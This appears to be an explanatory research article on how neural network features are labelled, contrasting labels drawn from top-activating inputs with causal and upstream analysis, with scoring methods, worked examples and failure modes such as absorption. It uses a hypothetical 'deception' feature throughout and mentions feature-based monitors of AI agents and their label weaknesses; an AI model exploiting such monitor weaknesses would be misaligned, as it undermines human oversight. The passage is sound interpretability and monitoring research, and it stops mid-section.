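# Labelling neural network features: top-activating inputs or upstream causes

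## What a feature label claims and what evidence can support it

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work concerns features, which are single neurons or particular combinations of neurons to which someone gives a meaning. A feature's activation is a number that measures how strongly it fires on a given input. Researchers give the feature a short label, such as "French text" or "deception".

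The usual way to label a feature is to run a large collection of text or images through the network, pick out the inputs that activate the feature most, and have a person or a language model describe what they share. The alternative is to look for what causes the feature to fire, both in the input and in earlier parts of the network. The two methods can give the same feature different labels, which is a practical problem for anyone who hopes to use a "deception" feature to warn of deception.

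### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then updates that vector in a series of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write each layer as two additions. If x is the vector at one token's position, then:

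x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix. The intermediate values in this calculation are the MLP's neurons. Every step only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of what all the earlier steps contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

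Many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated concepts. The common explanation is superposition. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so any one neuron helps represent many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this. It is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activity x as a few active features out of a very large number:

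z = ReLU(E·x + b) (encoder)

x̂ = D·z + c (decoder)

Here z is the list of feature activations, E and D are matrices of weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while penalizing large activations, which pushes most of z to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

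A transcoder uses the same two equations, but its x is the input to an MLP, and training compares its result with the MLP's *output*. It therefore approximates a step of the computation rather than describing a state of the network, as a sparse autoencoder does. This later allows researchers to read connections between features from the weights.

In both cases, each feature has its own encoder vector and decoder vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder vector as reading from the residual stream, which determines whether the feature fires, and the decoder vector as writing into the stream when it does. The same word may not describe both vectors.

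### Four claims in the word "deception"

Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet. They cautioned against inferring much from this, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. The label "deception" alone doesn't distinguish between the three.

Suppose a feature fires on the last word of this sentence: "She told the auditor that the firm had paid the invoices, though she knew it had not." A researcher who labels the feature "deception" might mean any of the following:

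- The feature fires on passages that involve deception and stays silent on the rest.
- In this sentence, the mismatch between what she said and what she knew makes it fire, as opposed to the auditor, the money or the word "not".
- Earlier features, say one for false statements and one for a person's knowledge, combine to produce the activation.
- When the feature fires, it pushes the model's output toward deceiving someone, or at least toward words about deceit.

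Labels mostly rest on evidence about which inputs the feature fires on. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a 2026 paper on automatic labelling, includes a prompt instructing the labelling model to treat strongly activating excerpts as its primary evidence and to use the output tokens only where they show a clear pattern.

Such excerpts are a poor guide to which part of the input matters, because the cause may be far from the token where the feature fires. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the failure to consider distant causes "locality bias". They took 128 MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the 20 text excerpts on which each fired most strongly, and estimated how much each preceding token contributed to the activation. The nearest eight tokens explained the firing well only in the first three layers.

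The cause may also be something absent from the input. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that image classifiers have neurons that fire more strongly when something is missing. A network can become more confident that a picture shows an Irish setter partly because the picture contains no snout of another breed, and looking at the setter would not reveal this.

Neuroscience has two terms that separate what a feature responds to from what it does. A unit's receptive field is the set of inputs, or the region of the input, that it responds to, and its projective field is its effect on later units and on the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to a 1988 paper by Lehky and Sejnowski, and points out that activations reflect only the receptive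 field.

The inputs that activate a feature often differ in meaning from the outputs it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) described the inputs and outputs of 250 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and kept the 215 for which both descriptions passed their tests. In 70.7% of these, the inputs and outputs did not mean the same thing. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", and no one could establish a connection between them. A language model helped to sort the pairs, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain, but it would have to be far too high for a label based on inputs to be a safe guide to outputs. A feature that fires on deception could promote suspicion or an apology rather than deception.

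### Which property of the input gets the credit

Running an input through a network is an experiment. The researcher chooses the input and the network's calculation is fixed, so if two inputs give different activations, some difference between the inputs is responsible. But the researcher has intervened on the whole input, while the label attributes the activation to one property of it.

Social scientists have the same problem when they use texts in experiments. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) discusses a study in which people rate a candidate after reading a biography that may or may not mention military service. The experimenter can learn the effect of each biography by assigning biographies at random. To learn the effect of *military service*, the experimenter must also assume that whatever else in the texts sways readers is unrelated, on average, to whether service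 is mentioned. This assumption can easily fail if some of the biographies that mention service also mention a dishonorable discharge. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) likewise distinguishes the effect of changing one perceived property while holding the rest of a text fixed from the effect of assigning the text a different label, since other attributes may change along with the label.

A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Let W be 1 for passages that involve deception and 0 for the others, let Z be everything else about a passage, and let a(W, Z) be the feature's activation. Writing "avg" for an average over the passages named after the bar, the difference between the two groups splits into two parts:

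avg[a | W=1] − avg[a | W=0] = avg[a(1,Z) − a(0,Z) | W=1] + (avg[a(0,Z) | W=1] − avg[a(0,Z) | W=0])

The first term on the right is the effect of deception itself in the passages that contain it. The bracketed term is the difference that would exist between the two groups even without deception, because of whatever tends to accompany it.

A feature might respond only to the word "secretly", with activation 10 when the word is present and 0 when it isn't. If the word occurs in 60% of passages about deception and 1% of others, the feature's average activation is 6 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, even though deception itself has no effect on the activation. If one passage in twenty is about deception, about three quarters of the passages that activate the feature will be about deception, so "deception" would look like a rather good label.

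*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If the negative texts in a dataset also have more typos, comparing average scores can make sentiment appear to have a large effect even when the reward model is completely insensitive to it.

A list of top-activating inputs is weaker evidence than these averages because it omits every deceptive passage on which the feature did not fire. The list shows how often deception is present when the feature fires strongly, but readers of the label tend to assume that the feature also fires when deception is present.

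*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. It counts a label's success in predicting activations on new text as an association, which does not confirm the feature's causal role. Feeding in a text is an intervention on the input, but the researcher has only observed that the property named in the label and the activation go together across texts.

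A different choice of inputs would change this. If the auditor sentence were paired with one in which the woman sincerely believed that the firm had paid, and little else was different, comparing the two activations would give evidence about deception in particular. Hesse and colleagues define a concept's effect on a neuron in this way, by comparing the activation with and without the concept in the same input context. Such pairs are hard to write, though. Reber and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4o to rewrite a text with a different sentiment, it nearly always corrected the typos too.

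### Input causes and upstream causes

A feature's activation has two kinds of cause. An input cause is a part of a given input, such as a token or an image patch, that would change the feature's activation if altered. An upstream cause is an earlier feature, attention head or weight that contributes to the activation. In the auditor sentence, "knew" might be an input cause, and an attention head that carries information forward from "told" might be an upstream cause. Attribution is a calculation that divides an activation among causes of either kind.

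Replacing "knew" with "believed" in an input may show that the word affects a feature without showing the route that effect takes through the network. Tracing the route may turn up earlier features whose own labels come from top-activating inputs, and any mistakes in those labels then carry over into the upstream explanation.

Knowing what caused a feature to fire on one input also doesn't establish a general rule for when it fires. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on one input because of an earlier feature for Polish surnames. On another input, an earlier feature for English surnames might make it fire instead. The Polish-surname feature might also fire on some inputs without the later feature firing.

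An edit to a network's internal state can change the output as predicted and still mislead about how the network normally produces that output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives a small example. An internal state has three numbers. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The rest of the network ignores the first number and adds the other two, so the output is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. Suppose a researcher guesses that the concept lies along a direction that mixes the first and second numbers, and copies A's value along that direction into B. B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, as predicted. But the edit changed the output through the second number, which is zero for both inputs without the edit.

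### What a valid label must do

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat a label as a verbal approximation of the function from inputs to activations. On this view, a label has to hold on new data, and they ask that it be tested on different inputs from those that suggested it. The label also has to be right about when the feature is inactive.

Two numbers measure this. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the label. Recall is the share of cases fitting the label on which the feature fires. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on the dogs and the cat:

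| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

(They use the two names the other way round, because they score the label as a predictor of the neuron. The table follows the definitions just given.)

Checking a label only against strongly activating inputs measures precision alone, which cannot show whether "pet" or "animal" is the right label. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that overly broad labels create an "illusion" of interpretability, and that the problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific.

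In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured both errors for labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They sampled 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6%. As defined above, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50, so about half of the firings did not fit the label.

The original scores were high because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%.

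A valid label must also predict how the feature responds when the input changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples. They rate it higher if it predicts activations on unseen positive and negative examples, and higher still if it holds up on near misses, which are inputs that almost fit the label, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Liu and colleagues require at least 80% of the prompts that fit a description to activate the feature, and at least 80% of closely related prompts outside it not to. For "deception", the near misses might include honest mistakes, sarcasm, and secrets that nobody lies about.

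Passing these tests supports a claim about inputs. It doesn't show that the network uses the feature as the label suggests, which Huang and colleagues also tested. They chose tasks that depend on the labelled concept, such as naming the year after a given year. They then replaced the neuron's activation with its activation on a different input, to see whether the answer changed to match that input. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels implied.

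## Labelling a feature from its top-activating inputs

Researchers used to read the inputs that activated each feature and label it by hand. This is impractical for a whole model such as GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 MLP neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to read the inputs, write a label for every neuron and help score the labels. Most of the labels scored poorly. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported a score of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, roughly 0.3% of the total, and described most of those neurons as not very interesting.

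Sparse autoencoders then raised the number of features into the millions. In July 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source research group, published a cheaper version of the procedure. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used it on autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The steps have hardly changed since 2023. A language model called the explainer reads excerpts with the tokens that activated the feature marked, and writes a label. A second model, the scorer, uses the label to make predictions about other excerpts.

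### Choosing the text and recording activations

A feature that never fires on the chosen text can't get a label, so the size of the dataset matters most for rare features. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, or about 3.8 million tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, but in an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of features still never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired.

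Among features that fired often enough to label, the choice of text made little difference to label quality. Excerpt length is harder to choose. Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 32 tokens at a time and expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. Using longer excerpts would mean showing fewer of them or paying for a stronger explainer.

### Top excerpts or the whole range

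Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations. Labelling features from their top excerpts is still common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, offers several labelling methods. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two popular ones, one using the top five excerpts and the other the top 20.

The argument for using the top excerpts is that a feature's meaning should be clearest where it fires hardest. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature seems to represent. But a label written from the top excerpts may leave out much of what activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues found one feature whose top excerpts suggested the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Excerpts from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and the television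 character Buffy. A label covering all of these was right for 93% of test excerpts, compared with 74% for the narrower one.

For another of their features, the top excerpts produced the better label. They were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the label based on them was right 89% of the time. When the explainer was given a random sample of everything that activated the feature, it wrote a vague label about prepositions and articles, which was right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

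Across more than 500 features, sampling excerpts from the whole range gave a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for using only the top excerpts. (Detection is defined below; guessing scores 0.5.) The gain is small, and the test somewhat favored whole-range sampling because the test excerpts also came from the whole range.

A compromise is to sample the whole range but give strong activations extra weight. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts activations into 20 bins by strength and weights each activation by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. A bin of 10 strong activations then has about 63% as much total weight as a bin of 1,000 weak ones, compared with 1% without the weighting.

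More excerpts help up to a point. Paulo and colleagues' median detection score rose from 0.71 with 10 excerpts to 0.74 with 40, and was 0.73 with 60.

The explainer usually sees only excerpts on which the feature fires, so it has little evidence about which inputs the label should exclude. OpenAI improved its scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and then revise the label using the neuron's activations on them. This requires extra calls to both GPT-4 and the model being studied, and most large labelling runs don't include it.

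### Marking the tokens and writing the label

Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 every token followed by its activation, one pair per line. Lee and colleagues thought this format was hard to read, and it took about four times as many tokens as the text itself. They instead showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, human ratings of the labels rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 there was no clear difference.

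Later comparisons also found small effects. Paulo and colleagues put delimiters around the firing tokens and listed their activations after the excerpt. Leaving the numbers out lowered the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.73. The numbers are easy to include in this format, so there is little reason to omit them.

The choice of explainer matters more, but the gains level off with stronger models. Labels from Llama 3.1 8B had a median detection score of 0.70, against 0.74 for the 70B version, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for a human. Asking the 70B model to reason step by step first didn't improve its labels.

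Some methods also show the explainer how the feature affects the model's output. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, an attempt to replicate an Anthropic method, gives the explainer 24 tokens around each peak activation and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. The resulting label may describe the feature's inputs, its outputs or a mixture, and a reader can't always tell which.

Labels in ordinary English also tend to be wordy. Boggust and colleagues had the explainer write labels in a small formal language, with separate notations for an exact string, any form of a word, and any word from a category such as colors. The language can also restrict a pattern to a context, so that a color word counts in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". The median label was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for one of the standard methods, and the labels were about as accurate.

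### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring. The scorer reads the label and some new excerpts and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a, over all tokens in all the excerpts:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. The usual test set mixes top-activating excerpts with random ones.

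Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues argue that it is also unnecessary for sparse autoencoders, whose features are zero almost everywhere, so that most of the task is to predict whether the feature fires at all. In detection, the scorer sees whole excerpts and answers yes or no for each. Its score is the balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of firing excerpts that get a yes + share of non-firing excerpts that get a no)

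Fuzzing works the same way, except that some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In EleutherAI's version, the incorrect examples are excerpts with marks on tokens where the feature did not fire.

These scores can disagree sharply. One label in Paulo and colleagues' data, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognize such a verb when it was marked, but the label didn't specify well enough which sentences activate the feature. Another label, about web links with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer had to guess which part of the link activated the feature.

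### A worked example

In this example, the feature again responds only to the word "secretly", but its activations now vary. An explainer that was given only its strongest excerpts has labelled it "deception". A real simulation would cover every token, but one word per excerpt is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Excerpt | Activation | Predicted from "deception" | Detection answer |
|---|---|---|---|
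| 1. He *secretly* copied her keys | 10 | 10 | yes |
| 2. The firm *secretly* paid the inspector | 9 | 10 | yes |
| 3. They *secretly* married in June | 8 | 5 | yes |
| 4. She *secretly* hoped for rain | 7 | 0 | no |
| 5. A *secretly* brilliant little film | 6 | 0 | no |
| 6. He *lied* to the auditor | 0 | 10 | yes |
| 7. She *pretended* to be asleep | 0 | 5 | yes |
| 8. The train *leaves* at noon | 0 | 0 | no |
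| 9. Add two *cups* of flour | 0 | 0 | no |
| 10. The river *froze* in January | 0 | 0 | no |

Both columns of numbers average 4. The numerator of the correlation formula is 70 and the two sums in the denominator are 170 and 190, so the simulation score is 70/√(170 × 190) = 0.39. The detection score is 0.60, because three of the five excerpts where the feature fires get a yes and three of the five others get a no. The label "the word 'secretly'", with predictions of 10 for the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest, would score 0.97 on simulation and 1 on detection.

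These results depend heavily on excerpts 6 and 7. A random sample of non-firing text would probably contain nothing about deception. If two more unrelated sentences replaced these excerpts, "deception" would score 0.78 on simulation and 0.80 on detection. If the test also used only the top three firing excerpts, the label's detection score would be 1.

The rarity of most features makes this worse. Suppose a feature fires on one excerpt in 1,000, and its label fits that excerpt and 1% of the others. Detection gives the label a score of 0.995. Yet the label fits about 11 of the 1,000 excerpts, and the feature fires on only one of those, or about 9%. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the non-firing excerpts from those that activate similar features, which would be a harder test. They also cite earlier findings that many labels don't distinguish a feature from its close neighbors.

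Two other scores take less compute. One measures how much more probability a language model assigns to an excerpt when the label precedes it than when a placeholder does. The other compares vector embeddings of the label and each excerpt. Neither tracked human judgment well. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their excerpts, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, and about 0.33 for each of these two scores.

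### Four scores instead of one

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each label in four ways, because a single number can't show whether a label is too broad, too narrow or wrong.

*Clarity* measures how well a feature's activations separate texts about the labelled concept from random natural text. A language model writes new texts about the concept for this test. If P is the share of pairs (one concept text and one random text) in which the concept text has the higher activation, clarity is |2P − 1|. It is 0 if the activations don't distinguish the two groups and 1 if they separate them completely.

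*Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural text. A language model rates each excerpt as clearly containing, partly containing or not containing the concept, and the partial cases are dropped. Suppose excerpts 1, 2 and 6 in the table above are clear cases of deception and 3 and 7 are partial. Pairing each clear case with each excerpt that contains no deception gives 15 pairs. The clear case has the higher activation in 10 of them, so responsiveness is |2 × 10/15 − 1| = 0.33.

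*Purity* measures whether the strongest activations belong to the concept. It uses the same ratings and lowers a threshold step by step from the highest activation, counting the feature as firing only at or above the threshold. With precision pⱼ and recall rⱼ at step j:

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

This gives 0.79 for the table, because the two inputs with the strongest activations involve deception. The low responsiveness comes mostly from "He lied to the auditor", which does not activate the feature.

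To measure *faithfulness*, Puri and colleagues set the feature to various strengths while the model writes, and record how often the concept appears in the output. If R₀ is this frequency with the feature switched off and R is the highest frequency at any setting, faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀. A rise from 10% to 28% would give a score of 0.2.

The Neuronpedia labels for 1,000 features of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder with 16,000 features averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness, 0.60 for purity and 0.17 for faithfulness. Low clarity often meant that a label was close but not specific enough. For example, one feature that fires on the idiom "under someone's belt" was labelled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the natural excerpts that activate it contain the word, but a model asked to write about belts seldom produces the idiom, so its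 clarity was low.

### How much a score says about the label

A scorer may be able to get the right answers without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked at 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The program that built the tests put more marks on the wrong examples than on the right ones, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number on the wrong examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

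Simulation has a similar weakness on the same site. Neuronpedia cuts most of its excerpts so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token, and always predicting a peak there gives a correlation of 0.73 without using the label. When Chen cut the excerpts at random positions instead, one scorer's correlation was 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with labels shuffled between features. So the labels carry information, though less than the usual scores suggest. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and didn't show that published rankings of features are wrong.

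The scores of individual features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, then repeated the process with a fresh random sample of activating excerpts. Lasting differences between features accounted for about 0% of the variation in simulation scores in both models, and for 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. Rewording the labels while keeping the excerpts fixed raised the simulation figures to 86% and 93%, so the choice of excerpts seems to be the main cause of the instability.

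Averages over many features varied less. In one of the models, mean detection scores stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections. These averages are useful for comparing autoencoders, but anyone relying on a single "deception" feature needs that feature's score, which is hard to estimate from one run.

### Agents that test their own labels

In some newer methods, the explainer can run experiments before it settles on a label. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes agents that label neurons with several meanings. One proposes broad labels from the top excerpts, others split these into simple parts and group them, and the last revises each description according to the neuron's activations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives an agent tools to generate, refine and rank hypotheses and run Python code.

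Liu and colleagues test inputs further from the original dataset. Their agent can insert any vocabulary token into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and see which tokens activate the feature. This could reveal triggers that are rare in that dataset. The agent also revises separate hypotheses about the feature's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them.

These methods address a real gap, since an explainer that can test "He lied to the auditor" would immediately find that the feature above does not activate on it. But an agent that revises its labels to raise a score will also exploit any flaw in that score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that a language model still makes the final judgment, and its mistakes may go unnoticed. Their system has three explainers label each of 16,384 features, applies three scores to every label, and directs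 human experts to the cases most worth checking. They treat agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability, but note that the explainers may share biases.

### Common practice in 2026, and why people use it

Most labels in use still come from one pass over strongly activating excerpts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor that uses a model's features to estimate whether an AI agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. They labelled selected features by having a language model summarize the top-activating examples. Many labels also have no score. For example, GPT-4o mini generated the label "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history" for a Llama 3.1 8B feature, and the feature's Neuronpedia page shows "No Scores" under it.

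The main reason is cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated that their method could label a million features for $200. Scoring those labels with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $5,900 by detection and $36,000 by the cheapest form of simulation. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) budgeted about $2.20 for people to evaluate one label of one neuron, or $2.2 million for a million neurons at that rate.

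The method also needs only inputs and activations, so it works the same way for a neuron, an autoencoder feature or a transcoder feature, even if no one understands the earlier layers. The labels are much better than chance. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median detection score was 0.74 for features of a trained autoencoder, 0.54 for those of a randomly initialized one, and 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

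Labels based on top-activating inputs are good enough for a search index. Neuronpedia lets users search the labels of more than 50 million features, too many to search by reading excerpts. A researcher looking for features related to deception can start there and run more demanding tests only on the few that look promising, although the search may miss features with wrong labels.

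## How labels from top-activating inputs go wrong

A label can be good enough for a search index and still misdescribe when its feature fires. These mistakes have different causes, and a test that exposes one kind may miss the others.

### Another dataset, another label

The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran sentences from four datasets through BERT and, for each dataset, collected the sentences that activated each neuron most. People then read each group and wrote down any pattern they saw. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences from another dataset had a different one. The readers recorded an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Linear combinations of neurons behaved the same way,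 so looking at directions instead of single neurons doesn't solve the problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together in BERT's internal space, and an ordinary dataset fills only a small part of that space. A neuron's top-activating sentences are those farthest along the neuron's direction, at the edge of the region the dataset fills. They look alike partly because they are close together, regardless of how the neuron behaves elsewhere in the space. Another dataset fills a different region, and the sentences at its edge may be about something else.

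Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two scores, one for how legalistic a sentence is and one for how sad it is. Contracts vary a lot in legalistic language and hardly at all in sadness, so a researcher who uses contracts will label the neuron "legal language". A researcher who uses novels will label it "grief". Coroners' reports might activate the neuron more than contracts or novels, but neither dataset contains any.

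Some concepts hold only among neighboring sentences, some throughout one dataset, and some across all datasets. A researcher can't tell which kind they have found from a list of top-activating inputs from a single dataset.

The obvious remedy is to use several datasets and see whether the label changes. EleutherAI found that the choice of text made little difference to the average quality of its labels for autoencoder features. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a feature can get good but different labels from two datasets, as BERT's neurons did. A "deception" label from web pages may therefore need checking again on the text that a monitor will read, such as records of an AI agent's work.

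### Weak activations that the label leaves out

A label can also fail within one dataset. In 10 million tokens of text, a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 fires 10,000 times, so its top 20 excerpts cover about 0.2% of the firings. If the feature also responds to other things at ordinary strengths, as the "buffer" feature did to "Buffy", the top excerpts won't show them. Researchers can detect this error by scoring the label separately on strong and weak activations and checking whether it does worse on the weak ones.

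Oikarinen suggests that highly activating inputs alone may describe autoencoder features better than they describe neurons, because each feature is closer to having a single meaning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They had GPT-4o mini label 200 features from up to 15 top-activating excerpts each, then tested each label on 50 excerpts that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random excerpts that did not. For one standard type of autoencoder, trained on Gemma-2-2B, the average accuracy was 0.90, so the scorer must have recognized at least 80% of the activating excerpts.

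So these labels carried over fairly well to weaker activations, though the use of random excerpts made the test a lenient one.

Sampling excerpts across the whole range of activation strengths takes little more work than using only the strongest. Kim and colleagues divided each feature's activating excerpts into four groups by strength and took five from each, so a reader can check whether the label still fits the weaker ones.

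### Exceptions that another feature covers

Sampling from the whole range of activations still shows only inputs on which the feature fires. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for inputs that fit a label but don't activate the feature. They used the first letter of a word, a property with a known answer. One autoencoder feature in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B appears to fire on words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate feature for variants of "short" fires instead.

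Feature absorption happens because autoencoders are trained to use few active features. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector of its "short" feature and keeping the general "starts with S" feature inactive on that word.

To show that this is enough to cause the problem, Chanin and colleagues trained a tiny autoencoder on artificial data. One property was present in 25% of inputs, and another in 5%, always together with the first. The table compares two ways to represent these properties, with names taken from the letter example. It assumes that the properties add perpendicular vectors of length 1, that decoder vectors also have length 1, and that the sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations.

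| Input | Share of inputs | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 75% | none active | none active |
| Starts with S, but isn't "short" | 20% | "S" at 1 | "S" at 1 |
| "short" | 5% | "S" at 1, "short" at 1 | "short" at 1.41 |

Both solutions reproduce the input perfectly, but absorption has a lower average penalty (0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27) than separate features (0.2 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30), so training favors absorption. The "S" feature then has perfect precision but a recall of 0.8. When the two properties occurred independently in the artificial data, the autoencoder learned both correctly.

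In the real model, Chanin and colleagues also checked that the "short" feature carried the information about the first letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction for "starts with S" in the model's activity. The "short" feature was only about a fifth as aligned with this direction as the main feature, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than doing the same to any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction before setting the feature to zero.

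They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measured rates are probably too low, because they counted a case only if the general feature did not fire at all and one other feature had by far the largest effect. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another position in the text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, extended the measure to cases where the general feature still fires weakly or several features share the absorbed part.

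Top-activating inputs don't reveal any of this. A list of S-words looks convincing without "short", so a reader wouldn't notice the omission. Comparing related features can help. An expert using Kim and colleagues' system found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label was accurate by itself, and the expert noticed the gap only by reading the two features' excerpts side by side.

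Contrast examples help if they include inputs that fit the label but do not activate the feature. To find them, a researcher needs an independent way to tell which inputs fit. This is available for labels about spelling but not for labels about deception, which Chanin and colleagues give as an example of behavior a feature would need to track completely. They concluded that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem, and they hope that methods designed for hierarchies of concepts will do better.

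### Features that respond to something missing

A feature may also stay silent because something in the input suppresses it. The neurons that Hesse and colleagues studied, which fire more strongly when a concept is absent, need only two kinds of connection: a positive one that drives the neuron and a negative one from a unit that detects the concept. In the simplest case:

activation = ReLU(a − b)

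Here a is the strength of a concept that excites the neuron and b is the strength of one that inhibits it. Activation is highest when a is large and b is zero, so the top-activating inputs contain the first concept but not the second.

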